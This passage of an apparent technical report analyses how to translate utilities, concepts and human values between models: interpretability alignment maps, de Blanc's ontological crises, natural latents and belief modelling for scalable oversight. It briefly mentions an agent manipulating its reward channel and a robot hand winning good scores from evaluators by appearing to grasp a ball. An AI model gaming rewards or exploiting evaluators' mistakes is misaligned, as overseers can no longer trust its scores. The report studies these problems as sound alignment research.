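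An earlier dispute concerned the same danger. Makelov and colleagues argued that changing some of a network's coordinates can alter its behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, which creates an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under their definition. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it doesn't show that every high score is genuine. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that those maps had partly learned the task themselves.

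### Limiting the map's complexity

A less drastic restriction would allow non-linear maps up to a certain complexity. This would have worked on the untrained language model with 410 million parameters, where an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly but maps with one or two layers didn't. It should also help more generally, because a small map can't store a table of all the mixed pairs the construction has to handle when there are many inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1) such pairs, which is 12 for four inputs but almost a trillion for a million inputs.

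If the algorithm is simple, however, the map can calculate the answers itself instead of storing them in a table. For example, comparing two short lists of numbers takes few steps, so a small map could do most of the computation that we attribute to the network. Any limit on the map's size would therefore have to depend on the algorithm, and nobody has a principled way of setting one.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may simply memorise its training examples. Some researchers proposed controlling for a probe's capacity to memorise, and others proposed measuring how long a description it needs or reporting accuracy and complexity together. The debate never settled which kind of probe is right. These methods are useful for comparing two maps, but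 they don't provide a cut-off beyond which a good score stops being evidence.

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using linguistic theory instead. They propose to allow only maps that fit linguistic rules, such as the one that changes the Turkish suffix *-da* to *-ta* after *kitap* ("book"), and to test whether switching a feature on or off produces the word forms that the rule predicts. This would stop researchers from searching through arbitrary algorithms until one fits. But the rule describes a pattern in the language, not how a network would encode it. Two maps could assign the same rule to different activations, and linguistics wouldn't help us choose between them.

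### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues themselves found a more promising test. In the main experiment with sentences about givers, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on entirely different names, they couldn't find a map, however complex, that worked for the randomly initialised model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

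Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without assuming linear encoding. This weakens the most striking result in the paper, because the perfect scores on random models seem to have depended on names that the map had already seen. But testing on new inputs isn't always enough. In the experiment with the two formulas, the wrong algorithm scored highly under non-linear maps even on examples outside the training set, presumably because those were of the same kind as the training examples.

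How much a test can reveal depends on which inputs it includes, even if the map is as simple as possible. In an example from an online discussion, a network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. An internal unit copies x, and the output copies that unit, so y has no effect on the output. In a rival algorithm, an internal variable copies y, and the output copies that variable. We map the algorithm's input to the network's y and its internal variable to the network's internal unit.

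If we test only inputs where x and y are equal, the wrong algorithm passes every test. For instance, if both inputs are 0 and we set the internal variable and the unit to 1, the algorithm and the network both output 1. But if x is 1 and y is 0, the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. Limiting the map's complexity wouldn't have helped, because this map just pairs each variable with a single unit.

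One response is to add the condition "x equals y" to the explanation. The algorithm then predicts the output correctly wherever the condition holds, but it is still wrong about which input causes the output. Testing inputs where x and y differ would be better. In a large language model, though, we may not know which variables always varied together in the tests, and some pairs may be hard to separate with realistic text.

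We could also examine the activations that an intervention creates. In the toy network, the first algorithm requires us to combine "first switch down" with "second switch up". If the network stored the two positions separately, this would produce pattern 3, its normal pattern for that input. Our map instead sends (4, 1) to activations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far activations after an intervention are from natural ones and compares this distance with accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

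Requiring activations to stay close to natural ones would exclude the map we built, but it would also be too strict for some good explanations. For example, the algorithm for the language models has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If we change this variable without changing the sentence, we create a combination that no sentence has, so we can't expect the resulting activations to match those of any ordinary input.

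### How this compares with Newman's argument

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss Newman, but their result has the same form as his. "Some map makes this network match the algorithm" and "some relation gives the world structure W" are both nearly empty claims because we can choose whatever map or relation we need. Ketland's theorem about Ramsey sentences is an even closer parallel, since it requires a theory to get the observations right, much as their result requires a network to get the outputs right. If we allow any map, implementing an algorithm requires little more than giving the right answers, keeping different inputs apart and having enough neurons.

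A network that never gives two inputs the same activations in any layer also resembles Chalmers's device that keeps a complete record of its inputs, since every layer contains such a record. Chalmers requires each variable to have its own region of the system, but this doesn't rule out an unrestricted alignment map, because each new coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer.

The theorem is harder to prove than Newman's claim, however, because Newman didn't have to preserve any existing relation. The equivalent of his construction for networks would be to relabel the activations and rewrite the network's computations to match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the fact that an algorithm that describes the original network also describes the rewritten one. Sutter and colleagues have to leave the network's computations unchanged. The later layers turn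 given activations into the same output whatever coordinates we use, so the proof must assume that each possible output is produced by some activations.

Researchers can also restrict the map in ways that were unavailable to Newman for relations between unperceived events. Activations are numbers, so we can define linear maps exactly, whereas Lewis had to leave naturalness partly unexplained. Whether networks encode a particular variable linearly is an empirical question, even if causal abstraction can't settle it alone.

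More importantly, a researcher can choose one map and then test it on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that some perfect map exists for those inputs too, but it may not be the one the researcher chose. The claim that this map matches the network with the algorithm can therefore be false, just as the claim that acquaintance forms a ring among these four people can be false.

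## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

When an artificial agent replaces its world model, its utility function still assigns numbers only to the states of the old model. The agent therefore needs something like an alignment map from the new model's states to the old ones.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, and temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, so the agent can't tell which of the new states to prefer.

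The agent could avoid this problem by valuing only its own percepts, since both models describe those the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, maximises the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about what the agents do to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and an agent may try to manipulate it. He would prefer that programmers choose utilities for a model they understand and then use a systematic procedure to translate them to another model.

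### What the map has to match

De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation, whose probability depends on the new state. De Blanc assumes that the agent's body determines the possible actions and observations, so they are the same in both models.

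Let U be the old utility function, and let φ be a map that takes each new state to an old one. A new state t then has utility U(φ(t)). If φ instead assigns t a probability distribution over old states, the utility of t is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to one. An isomorphism here is a bijection between the models' states that preserves the effects of every action and the probability of each observation in each state.

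De Blanc's paper doesn't mention Newman or symmetries, so the four-state example below, its counts and the conclusions about Newman's objection are this report's own analysis.

### Four states

Suppose the old model has states s1 to s4, with utilities 8, 3, 1 and 0, and the new model has states t1 to t4. If we know nothing else about the models, we can use any of the 4! = 24 bijections between their states. The four utilities are all different, so each bijection gives a different translation, and we can rank the new states in any order.

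Now suppose that the agent has two actions, waiting and moving on. Waiting leaves it where it is. In the old model, moving on takes it from s1 to s2, from s2 to s3, from s3 to s4 and from s4 back to s1. In the new model, moving on takes it round t1, t2, t3 and t4 in the same way. Once we choose a counterpart for t1, the transitions determine the others, so only four bijections remain:

| Counterpart of t1 | Utility of t1 | Utility of t2 | Utility of t3 | Utility of t4 |
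|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| s2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| s3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| s4 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A patient agent would move on until it reached the state worth 8 and then wait there, so each translation would make it stop in a different place.

Suppose next that the agent can see whether it is light or dark. States s1, s3, t1 and t3 are light, and the rest are dark. Since t1 is light, it must correspond to s1 or s3, so two bijections remain and t1 is worth either 8 or 1. If an alarm also sounds in s1 and t1 but nowhere else, then t1 must correspond to s1, and only one bijection is left.

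Knowing where the agent started can eliminate rows of the table, just as the alarm can. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines isomorphisms between decision problems for cooperating agents that must also match the probability of starting in each state. De Blanc's models don't include a starting state. If they did, and the agent was sure it had started in s1 in the old model and t1 in the new one, only the first row would remain, even without any light or alarm.

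We could also use cases that we can already describe in both models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns the new ontology's description of every case into the old ontology's description of the same case, where both descriptions are lists of numbers. In the four-state example, one case that we know is both s1 and t1 would be enough.

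### When all isomorphisms agree

It doesn't always matter that several isomorphisms exist. If the old utilities had been 8, 3, 8 and 3, the two bijections that match the light states would have given the same translation. The general rule, which de Blanc doesn't state, is as follows:

If the two models are isomorphic, all isomorphisms between them give the same translated utility function exactly when the original utility function U satisfies U(g(s)) = U(s) for every automorphism g of the old model and every state s in that model.

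The automorphisms in this rule have to preserve transitions and observations, but they may change utilities.

To prove the rule in one direction, suppose that no automorphism changes U, and let φ and ψ be two isomorphisms from the new model to the old one. Start from any old state, go back to its partner under φ, and then apply ψ. This gives a map g from the old model to itself, and g is an automorphism because it combines two isomorphisms. For every new state t we have ψ(t) = g(φ(t)), so

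U(ψ(t)) = U(g(φ(t))) = U(φ(t)).

For the other direction, suppose all isomorphisms give the same translation. Let φ be one of them and g any automorphism of the old model. Applying φ and then g gives another isomorphism, so U(g(φ(t))) = U(φ(t)) for every new state t. Every old state s is φ(t) for some t, so U(g(s)) = U(s).

The main step is to show that any two isomorphisms differ by an automorphism. Treutlein and colleagues prove this for their decision problems and add that the automorphism is unique for each pair. Unlike de Blanc's isomorphisms, theirs also preserve rewards and may rename actions and observations, but this step of the proof is the same.

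The number of translations equals the number of automorphisms of the old model divided by the number of those that leave U unchanged. The cycle without light or alarm has four automorphisms, the rotations. Only the one that moves nothing preserves the utilities 8, 3, 1 and 0, so there are 4/1 = 4 translations. If the utilities are 8, 3, 8 and 3, the rotation by two places also preserves them, so there are 4/2 = 2 translations.

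In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, researchers usually include the reward in the definition of a symmetry. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) requires a symmetry to leave both transitions and rewards unchanged, and gives the example of CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole and every situation is equivalent to its mirror image. Such symmetries can't make a translation ambiguous, because they never change the reward. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) instead looks for symmetries of the dynamics alone, which can make a translation ambiguous because they may connect states with different utilities.

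### What to do about a tie

Suppose there is light but no alarm. The two remaining isomorphisms then fit the structure of the models equally well, so de Blanc's requirements conflict. If φ depends only on structure, it has to treat s1 and s3 alike, so it can't be an isomorphism. Choosing between the isomorphisms requires something other than structure.

A map that treats s1 and s3 alike would send each light state in the new model to s1 or s3 with probability ½ each, and each dark state to s2 or s4 in the same way. Light states would then be worth 4.5 and dark ones 1.5. But de Blanc's procedure wouldn't choose this map. It scores a map and its reverse by how well each model can be used to predict the other, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Each isomorphism scores 0, the best possible. The averaged map, with a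 reverse map averaged in the same way, gives probability ½ to a next state that should have probability 1. This adds one bit to the score for each of the four states, under each of the two actions and in both directions, for a total of 16 bits. De Blanc searched for good maps by making small improvements from random starting points, so whether t1 was worth 8 or 1 would depend on the starting point.

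Treutlein and colleagues discuss a similar tie. Two players each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. If the players have no shared labels for the levers, they should both pull the tenth, because it is the only one they can both identify. An agent with averaged utilities would be similarly cautious. It would prefer a state worth 5 that it could identify for certain to a light state that might be worth 8 or 1.

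The players could also agree on a rule for breaking ties. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this can be optimal in their formal version of the problem, but they object that the point was to cooperate with strangers without relying on arbitrary conventions. An arbitrary rule is even less helpful for translating values. Two players who share a convention succeed whatever the convention is, but a translator who chooses the wrong isomorphism sends the agent to a state that the programmers valued at 1. The programmers must have had some reason for preferring s1 to s3, but the model's transitions and observations don't include it, so it would be better to ask them than to break the tie.

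### Does Newman's objection apply?

Newman's objection applies if the two models are only bare sets of states. Some bijection matches the old states with any four new ones, and we can give the new states any ranking. The objection doesn't apply directly once both models supply their own transitions and observations. These relations are then given, as acquaintance was in Newman's group of four people, and there may be no bijection that matches them.

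We can measure how informative a match is by counting the new models that could have failed to match. Suppose moving on from a given state always leads to the same next state. Then there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules for moving on among four states, and only six of them cycle through all four. If each state is also either light or dark, there are 16 times as many models, and an alarm multiplies the number by 16 again.

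| What both models specify | Bijections that fit | Utility of t1 | Possible new models that match the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the states | 24 | 8, 3, 1 or 0 | All |
| Also the transitions | 4 | 8, 3, 1 or 0 | 6 of 256 |
| Also light and dark | 2 | 8 or 1 | 12 of 4,096 |
| Also the alarm | 1 | 8 | 24 of 65,536 |

With transitions alone, the utility of t1 is as uncertain as it was with bare sets. The match is still far from trivial, because 250 of the 256 possible transition rules would have made it impossible. The uncertainty comes from the symmetry of the cycle, and a distinguishing observation such as the alarm removes it. Where Newman's objection applies, by contrast, more detail wouldn't help, just as recording everyone's height didn't help with the ring of acquaintances.

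De Blanc's assumption that actions and observations stay fixed plays much the same role as keeping "clicks" in a Ramsey sentence. In his corridor, the agent can move left or right and can see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Without this assumption, we could swap "left" and "right" in the new model's actions and observations, match the corridor with its mirror image, and send the agent to the left-hand end. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced. Someone would then have to say which new actions and observations correspond to the old ones.

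Someone sympathetic to Newman might object that a model's transitions are only a pattern until we say what they stand for. An isomorphism shows that t1 plays the same part in the new model as s1 did in the old one. It doesn't show that t1 has whatever the programmers liked about s1, unless the old model represented that feature. This limits what a translation can achieve, but the match isn't trivial, since most models have no state that plays that part.

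### When no isomorphism exists

If moving on from t4 leads to t2 instead of t1, the agent can leave t1 but never return to it. No state in the old model has this property, so none of the 24 bijections is an isomorphism. This is the opposite of Newman's problem, in which every bijection fits.

De Blanc's corridor is also a case of this kind, because the old model has four positions and the new one has five. The best map he found in ten runs sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second and fourth positions to the old second and third, and the middle position to each of those two with a probability of about ½. The right-hand end is still worth 1 and every other position 0, which is what de Blanc thought the agent should want.

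However, a search for the closest map gives an answer even when the models have almost nothing in common. In the four-state example, we can send every new state to all four old states with equal probability. Each new state is then worth (8 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3, so the agent has no preference among them. We therefore learn little from the best available map unless we also know how good the match is, and de Blanc doesn't say how bad a match has to be before the agent should reject it.

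Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses a similar failure for agents that have to learn their first model. The designers can't know what states the model will have, so they write the utility function as a specification that the agent must match to something in the model. In his example, the agent gets a utility of 1 when one of its action variables equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. This works if the learned model has exactly one unobserved variable. If it has none, the agent fails or has to keep learning, and if it has several, the specification is ambiguous. Hibbard expects designers to be able to write specifications flexible enough to find a match, but a more flexible specification is also easier to match to something the designers didn't intend.

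Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe ontological crises as cases where things we value turn out not to be part of better models. They suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, and that this is why we can keep our values when our knowledge of physics changes. De Blanc's first agent could likewise keep its concept of temperature and connect it to the quantum model. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels don't line up perfectly. Someone would have to decide which quantum states count as which temperature.

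### Choosing the relations

Newman's objection returns if the translator may choose which relations in the new model count. Suppose the translator wants t3 to be the best state and only has to show that *some* relation on the new states matches moving on in the old model. The translator can pair t3 with s1, t1 with s2, t4 with s3 and t2 with s4, and define a relation that leads from t3 to t1, from t1 to t4, from t4 to t2 and from t2 back to t3. The push-through construction gives a matching relation for each of the 24 bijections. If the translator may also choose what counts as light, dark and alarm in the new model, the translator can copy those in the same way.

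The error here is easy to see, because moving on from t3 takes the agent to t4, not t1. It would be harder to notice if the agent had learned a large model for itself, with perhaps thousands of relations among its variables. A translator could search them for one with the right pattern, and a match would then be informative only if there were few relations to choose from compared with the number of possible patterns. Newman required the same of any class of relations that was supposed to save Russell's theory.

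### Choosing the groupings

A new model often has more states than the old one, so the translator has to group several new states under one old state. Suppose the new model has 16 states, each combining one of four places the agent can be with one of four readings on a counter. The places form a cycle, like t1 to t4. The counter advances by one whenever the agent moves to the next place, and returns to the first reading after the fourth. If the translator may group these states in any way, there are 4¹⁶ ways to assign them to s1 to s4, or more than four billion, and the translator can give any state any of the four utilities.

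Reinforcement learning researchers use a stricter standard, called an MDP homomorphism, for maps between Markov decision processes (models with states, actions, transitions and rewards). According to *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a homomorphism maps two state-action pairs to the same counterpart, the pairs must have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each group of states. The reward condition doesn't restrict the translator, because the new states have no utilities until the map supplies them, and the map then gives every state in a group the same utility. But the probability condition excludes almost all of the four billion groupings.

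It still leaves 256 possible groupings. When the agent moves on, its place and the counter advance together, so the gap between them never changes. The 16 states therefore form four separate cycles, one for each gap. We can match each cycle with the old one in four ways, which gives 4⁴ = 256 groupings. One grouping sorts the states by place, and another sorts them by the counter's reading. With the second, the agent would try to reach a particular counter reading and wouldn't care about its place.

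Observations can exclude the counter. If light depends only on the agent's place, each cycle can still be matched in two ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groupings. If the alarm sounds only in the first place, only the grouping by place remains. As with Chalmers's clock and dial, a part of the model that reliably tracks something can satisfy a causal constraint without being what anyone had in mind.

The automorphism rule doesn't cover groupings. The old cycle has only four automorphisms, but the larger model has 256 acceptable groupings when we match transitions alone. A translation can be ambiguous even when the old model has no symmetries. Suppose that in an old model a candle is either burning or out, and both states lead to out. In the new model, the candle can be burning, smouldering or cold, and all three states lead to cold. If the agent can't observe the candle, cold has to correspond to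 out, but smouldering can correspond to either burning or out, and the transitions will still match.

### Matching only what has happened

The translator also regains much of this freedom if the map has to fit only the agent's actual history, as Putnam's mapping had to fit only what the rock actually did. Suppose the agent with four states has moved once, from t1 to t2. Eight bijections fit this history. We can choose any of four counterparts for t1, that choice fixes the counterpart of t2, and we can match t3 and t4 with the remaining two states in either order. If the agent also heard the alarm in t1, then t1 is worth 8 and t2 is worth 3, but t3 and t4 could still be worth 1 and 0 in either order.

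A longer history would help in this small model, since an agent that has completed the cycle has seen every transition. But in a model so detailed that no state recurs, the agent has visited none of the future states, so a map that has to fit only the past could give them any of the old utilities. This is a serious defect, because an agent uses its utility function to choose between futures.

De Blanc's procedure avoids the problem by comparing the models' predictions for every action in every state, including actions the agent has never tried. In the four-state example, the new model predicts that moving on from t2 leads to t3, so t3 must be worth 1. The translation is therefore only as reliable as this prediction. If moving on from t2 actually leads to t4, the agent may not discover its mistake until it reaches t4.

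## Translating concepts between agents with different models

When de Blanc's agent changes its model, it still has the old one and can compare the two state by state, but two separate agents may share nothing but what they observe. Suppose agents A and B watch the same lamp, which is on or off each day with equal probability. A explains this with one hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and expects the lamp to be on when the bit is 1. B uses two independent hidden bits, each also equally likely to be 0 or 1, and expects the lamp to be on when they differ. Watching the lamp can't show which model is better, since both make the same predictions.

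Suppose also that a day is worth 10 to A if A's bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and worth 10 to B if B's first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| B's two bits | Lamp | A's bit | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | on | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | on | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 1 | off | 0 | 0 | 10 |

We can state A's values in B's terms by saying that a day is worth 10 when B's two bits differ. But we can't state B's values in A's terms, because B's first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A's bit is. The best we can do is give both of A's states the average value, 5, and an agent with those utilities wouldn't care which state it was in.

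The first translation depends on the lamp. If the agents had no observation in common, we would know only that A's bit is fair, so it could translate to any of six fair bits in B's model: the first bit, the second bit, whether the two differ, and the opposite of each. Only one of the six is 1 exactly when the lamp is on.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be certain that it will be able to translate its concept into another agent's model, whatever that model turns out to be. They call hidden variables latents. Their starting point is Quine's observation that models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. They assume that both models contain the same two observable variables and give every combination of their values the same probability. They then define two conditions:

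- Mediation: once we know the latent, learning one observable tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each observable is enough, by itself, to work out the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it very precisely from any fairly large chunk of the gas. Once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no information about the state of another chunk far away.

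If we give A and B a second lamp that always agrees with the first, A's bit is a natural latent. It mediates between the lamps, because once we know the bit, we learn nothing more about one lamp by looking at the other. It is also redundant, because we can read it off either lamp. B's pair of bits mediates too, but it isn't redundant, because a lamp shows only whether the two bits differ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A's latent is natural and B's latent mediates, then B's latent determines A's. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given a value of B's latent, let p be the probability that A's latent has some particular value. We can work out A's latent from either lamp alone. The lamps are independent given B's latent, so the probability that both calculations give that value is p × p. But the two calculations always agree, so this probability is also p. Therefore p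 = p², so p is 0 or 1, which means B's latent determines A's.

The second lamp is essential because with only one, B could believe that the lamp comes on at random and have no hidden variable. With two, an agent that had no hidden variable and treated the lamps as independent would expect both to be on a quarter of the time, but they are both on half the time.

By Ketland's theorem, requiring a theory to match the observable facts constrains only the number of its hidden things. Wentworth and Lorell can guarantee more because they require B's latent to explain why the observations are correlated. But the match still depends mostly on the agents sharing observations. If we knew only the probabilities, and not that the agents were watching the same lamps, we could match A's bit with whatever explained any other pair of fair variables that always agree.

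The guarantee is also limited. We can work out a natural latent from either observable, so A could just as well say that it values days when the lamp is on. De Blanc wanted to avoid agents that value only their percepts. Wentworth and Lorell's observables can be things other than percepts, such as chunks of gas, but both models have to include them. An agent that switches from classical to quantum physics could keep its concept of temperature if, for example, both models made the same predictions about two thermometers.

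### Could a weaker condition be enough?

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If A's latent mediates but isn't redundant, some possible B has a latent that doesn't determine A's. B may use the first observable itself as its latent. Mediation then holds trivially, because once we know the first observable, the second can't tell us anything more about it. B may equally use the second observable. If both of these latents must determine A's latent, then A's latent must be redundant.

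Suppose that A believes in a hidden switch that is on half the time, and that each lamp independently shows the switch's position correctly nine times in ten. The lamps then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. B doesn't believe in a switch and expects the second lamp to match the first 82% of the time. The two agents make the same predictions about the lamps, but B's model has no variable that always matches A's switch. If A values the switch being on at 10 and off at 0, the closest translation into B's model gives a value of about 9.9 when both lamps are on, 5 when they differ and about 0.1 when both are off.

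The converse therefore depends on allowing B such an unhelpful model, and Wentworth and Lorell say that it holds "absent further constraints". A causal constraint could exclude some of these models. If B thinks that the first lamp influences the second, then B, unlike A, should expect the second to respond when somebody turns the first on by hand. The agents agree about everything they see when they leave the lamps alone, but an experiment could show that one of them is wrong. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions concern only probabilities, so they don't require the agents to agree about such experiments.

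The converse also requires that A's latent mediate. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that a constant would otherwise pass, since every model determines a variable that never changes.

Many observables have no natural latent, and in practice the interesting natural latents are only approximate. Grouping observations can improve the approximation. With five noisy lamps on each side of a room instead of one, the majority on either side gives the wrong switch position less than 1% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a similar case in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats the process. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By their theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines the first result to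 within about 0.12 bits.

They had earlier used a looser kind of redundancy, in which one observable must provide as much information about the latent as both together, even if some uncertainty remains. They conjectured that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, even approximately, a strict one does too. Their first proof contained an invalid step, and they announced a new proof in a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* a year later.

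### When the agents only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements about observations. Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Two agents, A and B, consider two messages of a million random bits each, where the second is either a copy of the first or independent of it. Suppose A gives independence a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, and B gives a copy that same probability. Each agent then expects the data to be, on average, at most about 50 bits more surprising to the other agent than to itself, a small difference for data containing at least a million bits. Yet A's natural latent is the entire message, while B hardly needs a latent.

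A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. B would also change its mind quickly, because if the first 60 bits of the two messages matched, it would think copying about 1,000 times as likely as independence. The example is therefore less worrying for agents that keep observing the same things, but it still refutes any guarantee based only on how close their current predictions are. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* reports a similar problem in machine learning, where some results about recovering hidden variables fail if their assumptions are wrong by an arbitrarily small amount.

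*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial remedy. If a latent stays approximately natural when we change the weights of the models in a mixture, it is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is a weighted average of several models of share prices, with market conditions as the latent. The test would fail if one of the models were a random number generator.

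Human values pose a more basic difficulty. A reader of the forum post suggested that if an AI's latent mediates and the latent a human cares about is redundant, the human could in principle work out their latent from the AI's. The same reader noted that people often care about things that typical sensor data doesn't come close to determining. Whether a friend is sincere might be an example. This is like B's first bit, for which the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation.

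### Modelling what a human believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré consider a human who scores an AI's behaviour without always understanding it, and whose values are hidden from the AI. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, and gave it a good score. Lang and Forré want to treat the score as an evaluation of what the human believed had happened.

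In their model, the human's ontology gives every possible behaviour x a list of numbers, λ(x), for how strongly each feature is present. The human assigns a reward to each feature, and R is the list of these rewards. When the human sees an observation o, she forms beliefs about how strongly each feature is present, ε(o). Then:

value of behaviour x = λ(x) · R

score for observation o = ε(o) · R

The dot means we multiply each feature's strength by its reward and add up the results. The AI has the scores and must work out the values.

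Suppose the AI describes behaviours and observations by its own features, λ′(x) and ε′(o). A linear ontology translation is then a linear function Ψ with Ψ(λ′(x)) = λ(x) for every behaviour x. It is belief-compatible if it also maps the AI's version of the human's beliefs to her actual beliefs, so that Ψ(ε′(o)) = ε(o).

A morphism goes the other way. It is a linear function Φ that turns rewards for the human's features into rewards for the AI's, so it is the part that translates values. For every R the human might have, Φ(R) must be among the rewards that the AI's model allows, and it must preserve the value of every behaviour and the score of every observation:

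λ′(x) · Φ(R) = λ(x) · R

ε′(o) · Φ(R) = ε(o) · R

If the AI's model doesn't restrict the rewards, we can get a morphism from a belief-compatible translation by transposing the matrix that defines Ψ.

If the human has B's two bits as features and the AI has only A's, there is no translation, because two days with the same A bit can have different first bits. If the human has A's bit and the AI has B's two, a translation exists but isn't linear. A linear function that gives 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0) must give 2 for (1, 1), where A's bit is 0. If the AI has a further feature that is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, we can subtract twice that feature from the sum of the two bits and get the right answer. The extra feature adds no information about the bits, so whether a linear translation exists depends partly on how the AI encodes what it knows.

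### What ties the translation to the human

The human's descriptions and beliefs are already part of the definitions, so a translation can fail. But behaviours and observations have to stay fixed, because if we could rearrange those too, we could match the human's "grasping the ball" with anything.

The names of the features matter less, because if we rename the human's features and move her rewards along with them, no value or score changes. Lang and Forré give an extreme case in which the only feature is "goodness", and each behaviour has as much goodness as the human thinks that behaviour is worth. This model fits any values, but it is useless because we would need to know the human's values to write it down.

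Without the belief-compatibility requirement, the problem with the robot hand returns. The AI may correctly describe the hand as in front of the ball, but it would then treat the good score as approval of that position. To avoid this, the translation has to preserve the human's mistakes as well as the facts.

Scores can also leave a person's values uncertain. In another example, a human judges computer code by whether it has a security vulnerability, contains a syntax error, is simple and is valid. She scores four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability that she overlooks. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, we can't tell from her scores how much she dislikes them, and even rewards that favour vulnerabilities fit the scores perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a vulnerability solves the problem. She still overlooks the other one, but the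 AI's model of her beliefs accounts for that. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the scores determine the value of every behaviour.

Assumptions about her values can fill some gaps too. Suppose she watches a hand press a button on a small grid but can't tell the top row from the bottom. A reward of 1 for pressing the button in one position and −1 for pressing it in the mirror-image position would cancel out in every score. Lang and Forré exclude such rewards by assuming that she values mirror images equally, which is the condition that makes automorphisms harmless.

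In practice, nobody can write down a person's whole ontology. Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a large AI model as λ′. They need Ψ to exist but don't need to find it, and they cite evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly. But Ψ's existence alone may mean little. If 1,000 behaviours produce 1,000 linearly independent lists of activations, a linear function can be chosen to give those behaviours any feature strengths we like. An unrestricted alignment map, of the kind Sutter and colleagues studied, is similarly flexible.

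The human's scores remove much of this freedom, but she would have to score at least 1,000 observations for them to determine the value of all 1,000 behaviours without further assumptions about the rewards. If the model is complete and a belief-compatible translation exists, any rewards that reproduce her scores also give every behaviour its correct value. This constraint comes from her judgements rather than from the structure of the activations.

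The weakest part of the proposal is ε′, the AI's version of what the human believes. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They admit that a model may imitate people in its answers but not in its activations, and they call the assumption that one can construct ε′ their "most precarious". They propose experiments but do not report any.

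### Human labels

Researchers often name the features they find in a network. A name such as "honesty" then stands in for the intended interpretation, because it is supposed to connect a pattern of activations with what people mean by the word. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 warning from the statistician Brian Everitt about factor analysis, which explains correlations between measurements by a few hidden factors. Everitt said that investigators tend to name a factor and then treat it as something real beyond the data. In his example, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for what certain tests have in common.

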